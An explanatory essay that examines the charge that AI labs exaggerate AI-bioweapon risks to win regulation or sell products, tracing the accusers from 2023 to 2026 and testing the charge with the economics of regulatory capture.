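# Are warnings about AI and biological weapons exaggerated to win regulation? The charge against AI companies and how to test it

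## What exactly is the charge?

The companies that build the most capable general AI models warn that their products could help people make biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best known of these frontier labs, test their models for this danger and publish the results. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, wrote in an essay that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people" (quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*).

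Critics say the labs inflate the danger, either to win laws that burden their competitors or to advertise how powerful their models are. Some compare the warnings to the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, in War on the Rocks, says views of what insiders are doing range from "prescient humility to a hoax or marketing stunt". The accusation combines several claims, most of which depend on the meaning of a few terms.

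### Biological weapons and who might want them

A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism or a toxin to harm people, animals or plants. It generally has two parts, the agent and a means of delivering it, according to *What are biological weapons*, an explainer from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The treaty that bans such weapons has 189 states parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*.

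The debate often blurs the line between chemical and biological weapons. Several specialists interviewed for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) illustrated their worry about biological weapons with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. But that attack used sarin, a nerve agent and therefore a chemical weapon. The cult's separate attempts at biological weapons failed, although a virologist with a doctorate led the work. Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that a chatbot might have helped with some of what went wrong, but grants that the cult failed for other reasons too.

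A state, an organised group or a lone attacker might want a biological weapon, but each lacks something different. States have laboratories but often have little use for the weapons. Sandbrink notes that the United States never included the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and could have harmed friendly troops. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports a more general objection from practitioners with decades of laboratory experience, who said that nobody can time or aim a virus and that a bomb or a gun works better for almost any purpose.

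Lone attackers usually lack the skill to make a biological weapon, and few people who have it want to carry out an attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer points out, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Amodei fears that AI will give the skill to people who already want to attack. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. Evidence that a disgruntled postdoctoral researcher could carry out an attack with a chatbot's help does not establish the much larger claim that "anyone with a chatbot" could do so.

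### Two kinds of AI

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly from text, and it answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. A biological design tool learns from biological data and predicts or designs things such as proteins and genomes. Sandbrink, who introduced the term "biological design tool", expected language models to put existing capabilities within reach of more people, and design tools to raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm that a skilled actor could do. Together, the two could let more people reach that higher ceiling.

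Design tools have advanced quickly since he wrote. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, reported that AI had composed complete working genomes; 16 of the designs became viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But a bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks argues that, though AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks, they cannot invent a novel virus from nothing, and that anyone making one would still need the ordinary biology supply chain.

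In judging the charge against the labs, it matters a good deal whether the evidence concerns language models or design tools. Frontier labs mainly sell language models. Many design tools come from universities, and anyone can download most of them. A laboratory result with a design tool doesn't directly support a warning about a chatbot, and a law aimed at the largest chatbots might not cover design tools. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) acknowledges that how much language models add to the risk by themselves is disputed, but finds clearer risks when the two kinds work together. That combination may become routine. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run design tools for users and explain the results in plain language.

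### Uplift

The technical question in this dispute is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI system than with whatever they would otherwise use. Researchers call this difference uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models enable people "to perform better than with internet-only resources". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its own models, uses the word for the additional *risk* that a new technology brings compared with existing tools such as web search. The two meanings are close and easy to confuse in an argument, but a better test score is not the same as a greater danger to the public.

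Suppose that 100 people with no training in biology take a written test with the help of a chatbot, and 30 pass. A control group of 100 similar people takes the same test with a search engine but no chatbot. If 28 of the control group pass, the chatbot made a difference to about two people in 100, but if only five pass, it made a difference to about 25. We can't tell which is the case from the chatbot group's results alone. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) criticized an influential early exercise with students for lacking such a control group.

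Even a well-controlled comparison measures only the task that the researchers set. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For this reason *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, separates knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", which can be observed only when people attempt the work at a bench. Continuing the example, suppose the chatbot raises the pass rate from 5 to 30 per cent, and one in a hundred of those who pass can also do the laboratory work. Out of 10,000 people, the number who complete both stages rises from five to 30. Sceptics and people who fear a pandemic will read this result differently, because 9,970 people still fail but 30 succeed. If nobody who passes can do the laboratory work, the sixfold rise in the pass rate does not increase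 the number who complete both stages.

A dispute in September 2026 concerned five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who had seen no case among them "that couldn't have been achieved without AI" but added that AI puts the methods within reach of a wider audience. Both remarks can be true, because uplift may be close to zero for a trained virologist and considerable for somebody else. A figure for uplift therefore means little unless we know whose uplift it measures.

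### The charge taken apart

With these terms in hand, the accusation separates into five claims:

- The labs overstate the risk.
- They know that they overstate it.
- They do it for gain.
- The gain is regulation that hurts rivals, or publicity for a powerful product.
- Governments changed policy as a result.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence warrants, whatever the motive. A lab can do this in good faith. It can also exaggerate knowingly without seeking money, for instance because its staff believe that nobody listens to a measured warning. Seeking regulation is also different from seeking publicity. A company can advertise without a new law, and a law strict enough to hamper rivals may also hamper the company that asked for it. Critics who allege regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated firms instead of the public, need to show that companies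 exaggerate to win regulation, while critics who call the warnings marketing do not.

The claim about policy is hard to prove. In June 2026 executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined a call for Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers, as SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* reports. By November the US government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline in the news digest of Homeland Security News Wire. But Sandbrink had recommended mandatory screening in 2023 and noted that leading DNA suppliers wanted a regulatory baseline, so the timing alone doesn't show that the labs brought about the rules. Moreover, the burden of this measure falls on companies that sell DNA, which don't compete with the labs.

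A lab's warning, then, may be one of three things. It may be a sound assessment, which is sincere and roughly correct about the size of the risk. It may be a sincere error, which the speaker believes but which overstates the risk. Or it may be strategic alarm, in which the speaker claims more risk than they believe there is because alarm brings a benefit. Invented figures for the yearly chance of some disaster show how these differ.

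| Reading | What the lab believes | What it tells the public | The actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound assessment | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| Sincere error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Strategic alarm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Unknown; perhaps 1 in 10,000 |

The public hears the same warning in every case. Experiments in biology can help to tell a sound assessment from a sincere error, but they can't tell an honest mistake from deliberate exaggeration, because they don't show what the speaker believed. The last cell of the table is open because a lab that claims more danger than it believes in could still be right by accident, if its private estimate was too low.

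Real companies are more complicated than the table suggests. A safety researcher may fully believe a warning that a communications department then chooses to amplify. People can also come to believe something sincerely because it suits them. Company statements are also sometimes reassuring. When biosecurity experts reported in April 2026 that chatbots had given them dangerous advice, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Anyone who argues that the labs always profit from fear has to explain such reassurances.

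### What a motive proves

Much of the argument about the labs is about their interests. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* complains that people treat the developers' alarm either as proof of danger or as a sign of some financial scheme, and neglect to examine the risk itself. One of the mistakes here is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from.

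Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. Her position may still be right despite her poor motive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, a factory owner's study finds that the factory's pollution is within the law, which may be true even though it serves the owner. Similarly, a maker of smoke alarms profits from warning people about a real danger. A lab could gain customers or a favourable law from a warning that was correct in every detail. A lab with nothing to gain could also make an honest mistake, perhaps because its staff were so impressed by a model's written answers that they forgot how hard the laboratory work is.

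The companies' motives are still relevant. Klement points out that people often infer that a belief is true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. Many readers reason this way about AI. They think that the labs know their models better than anyone and are frightened, so there is probably something to be frightened of. A commercial motive gives another possible explanation for the warning, which weakens the inference but does not change the danger itself.

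Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real before any lab speaks. If a lab would warn 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time when it is not, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 69 per cent. Now suppose the lab gains so much from raising alarm that it would warn 80 per cent of the time even when there is no danger. The same warning then raises the estimate only to about 22 per cent. The warning is nearly worthless as testimony, but it would be evidence of safety only if the lab were *more* likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. Klement calls such a source "anti-reliable" and thinks such sources are rare.

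This discount applies to claims a lab makes without published evidence. If a lab publishes an experiment with a control group and enough detail for outsiders to check it, readers no longer depend on the lab's word alone, though they can still fairly ask whether it withheld other results.

The accusers have interests too. Peppin and colleagues, who found that the evidence as of 2024 did not support the popular concerns, include people at Cohere and Mistral, companies that build language models and would be subject to any rules. On the other side, Sandbrink disclosed that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much work on risks from AI, funded his doctoral research. These interests don't show that either paper is wrong.

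### Today's models and tomorrow's

Much of the disagreement is between people talking about different years. The Irish Times describes the labs' concern as being about *future* models. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have had a relatively limited net effect on the risk but models built specifically for biology could change this, according to Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. An executive who fears future models may therefore agree with a biologist who is unimpressed by current ones.

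Statements about the present also go out of date. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk, and they asked for better ways to study later ones. A year later, according to Transformer, OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI is an interested party, but a study of earlier models cannot refute its claim.

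Each side can exploit the confusion. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, an opinion piece, dismisses the biologists who push back and argues that society must plan for what AI will be able to do by the time defences are ready. That is a reasonable way to plan, because laws take years and outlast the models that prompted them, but it isn't evidence that the danger exists now. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* distinguishes present from future danger, saying that no public evidence shows an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own and that the risk is serious but prospective.

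Forecasts are harder to check than reports, especially when they have no deadline. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, told The Irish Times in September 2026 that his side anticipated a major disruption, potentially including "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". Anyone will be able to check by the autumn of 2027 whether such an incident happened. Amodei wrote that if enough malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He may be right, but "sooner or later" sets no deadline, so no year without an attack could count against his forecast.

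## Who accuses the labs, and how has the accusation changed since 2023?

In 2023, the first people to accuse AI companies of profiting from fear were talking mostly about human extinction. Biological weapons became a separate subject of the accusation in 2024, and accusers have since moved between biology, cyberattacks, lost jobs and runaway machines, sometimes within one interview. At first they named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, but by late 2025 most of them meant Anthropic.

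### 2023: extinction and open source

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023). The essay dealt with AI in general, and Fortune (2023) counted five risks that Andreessen tried to debunk, including unemployment and inequality. To explain the fear, he wrote that large companies "stand to make more money" if regulation turns them into "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and open-source projects (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). In excerpts on buchman.co.il, he gives his own warning, that Chinese dominance of AI is the single greatest risk, and wants governments to let big AI companies build as fast as they can, provided that the companies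 don't capture their regulators.

That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". In the same post, which DailyAI reproduced, he told a group of worried scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that they were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. In his account the scientists were helping the lobbyists, whatever they intended, rather than lobbying themselves.

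Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a similar charge at about the same time. Business Insider (2023) reported that he told an Australian newspaper that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Above all, he opposed a system of licences for AI. He said he favoured "thoughtful regulation", according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

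Hassabis denied in a CNBC interview, which NBC Chicago carried, that DeepMind was trying to achieve regulatory capture. DeepMind was then advising the British government ahead of its AI summit, so LeCun was right that the company had influence on policy. But a company would also seek influence if it honestly feared its product.

LeCun and Ng were answering predictions of extinction. Altman and Amodei had also warned about biological weapons that year, and a separate reply to that warning followed in 2024.

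### 2024: the charge reaches biology

The reply came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* recalls that Altman had asked for regulation of models "that could help create novel biological agents", and that Amodei had told Congress that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large biological attack. It contrasts these warnings with several studies from early 2024, which it interprets as showing that language models added little to the danger. ITIF concludes that if legislators had acted on the early warnings by banning open-source language models, they would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer.

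ITIF's accusation is milder than LeCun's. It describes an "about-face" by scientists, academics and the technology industry, who had spoken too soon and then looked more closely. It doesn't say that anyone lied, so in the previous section's terms it accuses the labs of sincere error. ITIF relied partly on an OpenAI study that found GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. A company trying to raise alarm had no obvious reason to publish that, although a reassuring result also made it easier for OpenAI to keep selling GPT-4.

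Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, aimed to prevent catastrophes including mass-casualty attacks with biological weapons. Andreessen's firm, LeCun and Ng opposed it, arguing that it would hurt start-ups and open models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. OpenAI also opposed the bill, which counts against the claim that the labs as a group were using fear to get such laws passed.

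### 2025: the White House takes up the charge

In February 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He added that when "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", officials should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit, according to Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*. He was speaking about AI safety in general and named no company in that passage.

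David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, made a more specific accusation. In May 2025, he said on the podcast he co-hosts that Anthropic habitually took a legitimate concern and gave the press the most sensational version of it. One of his examples was the company's earlier warning about biological weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of his campaign. Sacks accepted that superintelligence and mass unemployment were worth worrying about, but he thought Anthropic had hyped them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for" and suspected "an agenda".

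His best-known statement had little to do with biology. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

Sacks was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published the day before. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that the creatures are real. He mentioned bioweapons once, in a list of dangers that he thought his audience should spend less time convincing people about, so that they could spend more time listening to the public. Another passage gives more grounds for suspicion.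 "A public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things," Clark said, and he wanted policy ideas ready for the crisis that he was sure would come. He plainly understood that alarm can help pass laws, but he was describing how politics works, and the policy he asked for was more disclosure by companies such as his own.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed California's Senate Bill 53, a transparency law, only because Congress had not acted. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he compared the law's required disclosures to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help the whole industry.

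A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) published a longer answer, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that the California law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us."

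The exemption is a good answer to the complaint that Anthropic wanted to burden small companies with paperwork. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic earns money from start-ups that build on Claude but may lose it to those that train rival models. Amodei didn't defend the biological warnings in this statement, and had no need to, since Sacks's post hadn't mentioned them.

Some people who distrusted Anthropic's position still thought its leaders were sincere. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Albergotti (2025) gave his impression, based on many years of experience with corporate spin, that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reported the view of Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI more than Anthropic does. Shapira agreed that the staff were genuinely worried, but he called the company hypocritical because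 it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while it keeps building the technology.

LeCun made the accusation again later in 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberespionage operation in which, it said, AI did most of the work with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy had responded to the report by demanding tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Neither LeCun nor Sacks was chiefly discussing biology, though people sometimes cite this quarrel and Sacks's post as verdicts on the biological warnings.

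### 2026: officials change their tone

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) extended the accusation to campaigners. He wrote that a British group had tested which messages turn the public against AI, and had found that talk of extinction largely failed, while warfare, the environment, lost jobs and harm to children worked better. Biological weapons are not among the messages he lists. Ng said he respected people who sincerely fear extinction, but objected to organisations that pick whatever fear will sway the public at a given moment. He still accused companies, both those "pursuing regulatory capture" and those advertising the power of their technology.

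Testing messages is weaker evidence of bad faith than Ng suggests. An anti-smoking charity also tests its slogans, and it believes all of them. But the practice does show that how much a campaign emphasizes a danger can depend more on how the audience reacts than on how large the danger is, which is a reason not to judge the danger by how much the campaign emphasizes it.

Meanwhile the Trump administration was changing its mind. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a risk to national security. The administration, which had scrapped its predecessor's safety-testing requirements, began to discuss reviewing new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to theirs, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. (The columnist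 discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

The officials who came to take Anthropic's warnings about Mythos seriously had no wish to flatter the company. At the time, they were in court defending their decision to label it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Their change of mind is therefore reasonable evidence that the warnings were more than salesmanship. But the warnings were about hacking, and a model's skill with software is weak evidence of whether it can help a novice in a laboratory.

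Sacks was not persuaded, but by July 2026 his complaint had shifted to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A Chinese one, Kimi K3, had come close to the best American systems, and dozens of companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict such models. Anthropic did not sign. Sacks said the company "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Amodei answered that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). In 2023 LeCun had accused OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of wanting to crush open models, but by 2026 OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind, publicly opposed restricting them.

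By that summer, however, the labs were moving closer together on regulation. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published proposals for it, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that the people with the most money and the most to lose from a slowdown were lobbying hardest for rules. In August Sacks attacked a plan for government testing of models before release, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. When the labs called for slower development in September, he told them to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that the law on defective products could discipline them.

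By November, after Democrats had won control of Congress, Sacks was predicting something worse than capture. He expected a federal AI department to withhold approval from models until they satisfied its censors, creating "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 he had written that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself", where AGI means AI that matches people in all areas. He may have changed his mind as the models improved. But anyone who treats a lab's frightening forecast as a lobbying tool should view Sacks's forecast of a censorship state the same way.

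The argument returned to biology in the autumn, when Anthropic disclosed the five cases of users who had hidden their countries. Some academic scientists thought the company was making too much of ordinary research. One of them, Kristian Andersen, spoke of "just basic research", and worried that companies like Anthropic could decide that a line of research was dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson, who collected these reactions and wants stricter rules for virology, pointed out that people doing innocent research don't usually conceal who they are. Andersen was worried about a private company's power over research, and none of these reactions concerned regulatory capture. Academic biologists also have an interest here, because the company's safeguards may interrupt their work.

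The older charge came back after Anthropic sold shares to the public. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece (Wilcox, 2026), says Anthropic used "relentless, sci-fi warnings" to persuade Washington that tighter rules were needed. One of its examples is Amodei's fear that AI could help someone create "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Wilcox mocks the idea but offers no biological argument against it.

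### The critics who call it advertising

Another group of critics thinks that frightening talk about AI sells the product. In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated publicity and turns it into a warning. He was mainly criticizing academics and journalists, who he thought were spreading the industry's boasts while believing that they opposed them. In a 2023 *Los Angeles Times* column, the journalist Brian Merchant made a similar argument about the companies themselves, saying that their warnings attract customers, who assume that a product that might end the world can also handle routine office work.

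These critics also say that imagined catastrophes draw attention away from present harms. In 2024, Heidy Khlaaf and her co-authors at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, wrote that the debate over whether AI might help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon had crowded out discussion of the AI that armed forces were already using for surveillance and targeting.

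Andreessen and Merchant agree on little except that AI companies profit from fear. Andreessen believes AI will be immensely powerful and wants few rules. Merchant and AI Now doubt much of the promised power and want governments to deal with the harm AI is already doing. Critics of this kind see Andreessen himself as a salesman. Disconnect, a newsletter hostile to the big technology companies, treated his essay as a new story to replace the collapsed hype about cryptocurrency, which his firm had done much to promote.

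The accusations of advertising and regulatory capture also predict different behaviour. A lab that talks about danger only to advertise would want to impress customers without prompting legislation, while a lab that wants to capture its regulators needs legislators to act. Using danger as advertising would also be risky, because the government might restrict the lab's products. In June 2026, a national-security directive from the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. The company, which says it had about 90 minutes' warning, could not check its users' citizenship and cut off everyone.

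Experiments in biology would also affect the two accusations differently. If a good trial showed that chatbots give novices substantial help in the laboratory, it would badly damage the claim that the labs are exaggerating their products' powers. Much of the capture accusation would survive, because a lab can use a real danger to obtain a law that mainly hurts its rivals. Accusers often miss this difference because they make both accusations at once. LeCun did so in 2023, when he complained about lobbying and also said that talk of superintelligence was diverting attention from problems such as the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

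The fullest rebuttal of both, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, appeared in October 2026. It argues that researchers with nothing to sell are as worried as the companies, and cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10 per cent or more. It also shows that the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Altman called for governments to regulate it in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI.

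This makes it very hard to believe that the executives invented their fears to sell a product. But nearly all the evidence is about superintelligence and extinction. Someone who has sincerely feared superintelligence since 2013 could still overstate how much this year's chatbot would help a person trying to poison others, either by mistake or because he thinks a vivid example will get people to listen.

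Breakthrough Journal mentions, without endorsing, some cynics' theory that the labs want to slow down because they are tired of pouring money into a race that nobody can win. So people have now accused the same companies of exaggerating danger both to sell more AI and to spend less on building it. Each accusation could be true of a different company, or of one company at different times, but a theory of motive that fits any behaviour explains very little.

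### What the accusers stand to gain

Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in start-ups and campaigns for them under the name "The Little Tech Agenda". In the agenda's summary on its website, the firm describes harmful government policies as the greatest threat to start-ups. Strict rules on AI could cost it a great deal. When LeCun made his accusation in 2023, he worked for Meta, which let anyone download its Llama models for free, and any ban on doing so would have hurt the company. He now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten. Ng runs an AI education business and a fund that builds AI start-ups. Sacks is a venture capitalist who served an administration that was lobbying to block state AI laws. That administration later fell out with Anthropic over the Pentagon's contract.

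Merchant and Vinsel have no AI company to protect, though a writer known for scepticism about technology has a reputation to maintain. On the other side, Wilcox points out that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early backer of Anthropic, helps fund a centre that trains journalists to cover AI and places them in major newsrooms.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who wants stronger AI safety measures, questioned what Anthropic really stood for after a draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including the aggressive filtering of biology questions, and conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one.

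## What could a lab gain from alarm, and what laws have labs asked for?

Critics can find an ulterior motive for almost any decision a company makes. One can test such a suspicion by working out who would profit from a particular rule, and by how much, and then checking which rules the company supported. Economists have done this for other industries since the 1970s.

### How a company can profit from rules

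George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and fixed prices. Barriers to entry avoid a drawback of subsidies, which draw in newcomers who want a share. When Stigler wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not let in one new major carrier since Congress created it in 1938.

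Stigler's most careful example was trucking. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail journey was long, so trucks threatened the railways less. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed twice the payload for trucks that served a single railway station and so did not compete with trains. Heavy trucks do damage roads, but the details of the rules also followed the railways' interests.

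Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. An essay in ProMarket says he "overclaims". His theory is hard to refute because he treated rules that plainly hurt an industry as exceptions his theory could explain. His colleague Sam Peltzman later took the milder view that a rule can improve safety and still favour big companies, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established drug company can afford it more easily than a small one. After the American banking reforms of 2010, many small banks closed. So a rule against biological misuse could do some good and also suit the largest labs.

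*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might welcome an expense that its rivals also bear. "It is better to compete against high cost firms than low cost ones," the paper says, and raising rivals' costs can be profitable even if none of them leaves the market. Suppose a rule costs a lab with 50 million subscribers $1 a year per subscriber, but costs its rivals $5. If the rivals raise their annual prices by $3 to recover part of this, the lab can do the same. If it keeps its subscribers, it earns an extra $100 million a year after covering the cost of the rule.

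In a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*, Bruce Yandle, a former federal economist, described how such rules find support. In his example, Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because it shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and the bootleggers shared the benefit. In the dispute over AI, critics cast biosecurity researchers as the Baptists and labs as the bootleggers. But the bootleggers can benefit without exaggerating the harms of drinking, or saying anything at all, and the Baptists may be right about those harms. A lab can also play both roles if its staff believe in a rule that is good for its business.

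### What a $20 million rule would do

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, write a safety plan and pay auditors, and that this costs each company $20 million a year (an invented figure), whatever its size. The last column shows what happens if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, as California's Senate Bill 53 does for its main duties.

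| Yearly revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.03% of revenue | 0.03% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $100 million | 20% | Nothing |

Without the exemption, the rule could ruin the smallest company while barely affecting the largest, as Andreessen and other critics describe. But the largest company would gain very little. If the smallest closed and all its customers moved to the largest, the largest company's revenue would grow by about 0.15 per cent. Its serious competitors are other very large companies, which can also afford the $20 million. A barrier would be worth much more to it if it stopped a start-up that would have become a serious competitor in five years, though nobody can know in advance which start-up that is.

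The exemption gives the small company an advantage over the large one. Companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold suffer most. Suppose a company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. Just below the threshold, it earns almost $100 million and pays nothing for compliance. Above it, the company needs $600 million in revenue to earn the same profit. Some companies might therefore choose to stay small or sell themselves to a bigger one.

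Big firms may have helped shape a law even if it exempts small ones. Stigler noticed that politicians tend to give small companies more than their market share would suggest. The oil industry as a whole wanted the American government to ration the right to import cheap oil, but when it did so in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent.

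### Why open-weight models matter more

The large labs have more to fear from open-weight models, which anyone can download. A customer who can run a nearly equal model on rented computers will not pay a high price for a closed one. In Stigler's terms, the open-weight model is a substitute, and he observed that "butter producers wish to suppress margarine". If a lab with annual revenue of $65 billion lost a tenth of its sales to open-weight models, it would lose $6.5 billion a year, 325 times the $20 million it spends on compliance. A lab that wanted to profit from regulation would therefore care much more about a ban on open-weight releases than about safety reports.

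A law can have much the same effect as a ban on open models without mentioning them. A developer can't fulfil a lasting duty to switch off a dangerous model, or to block dangerous users, once thousands of strangers have copies. An early version of SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. After complaints from supporters of open models, the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, limited this duty to copies the developer still controlled.

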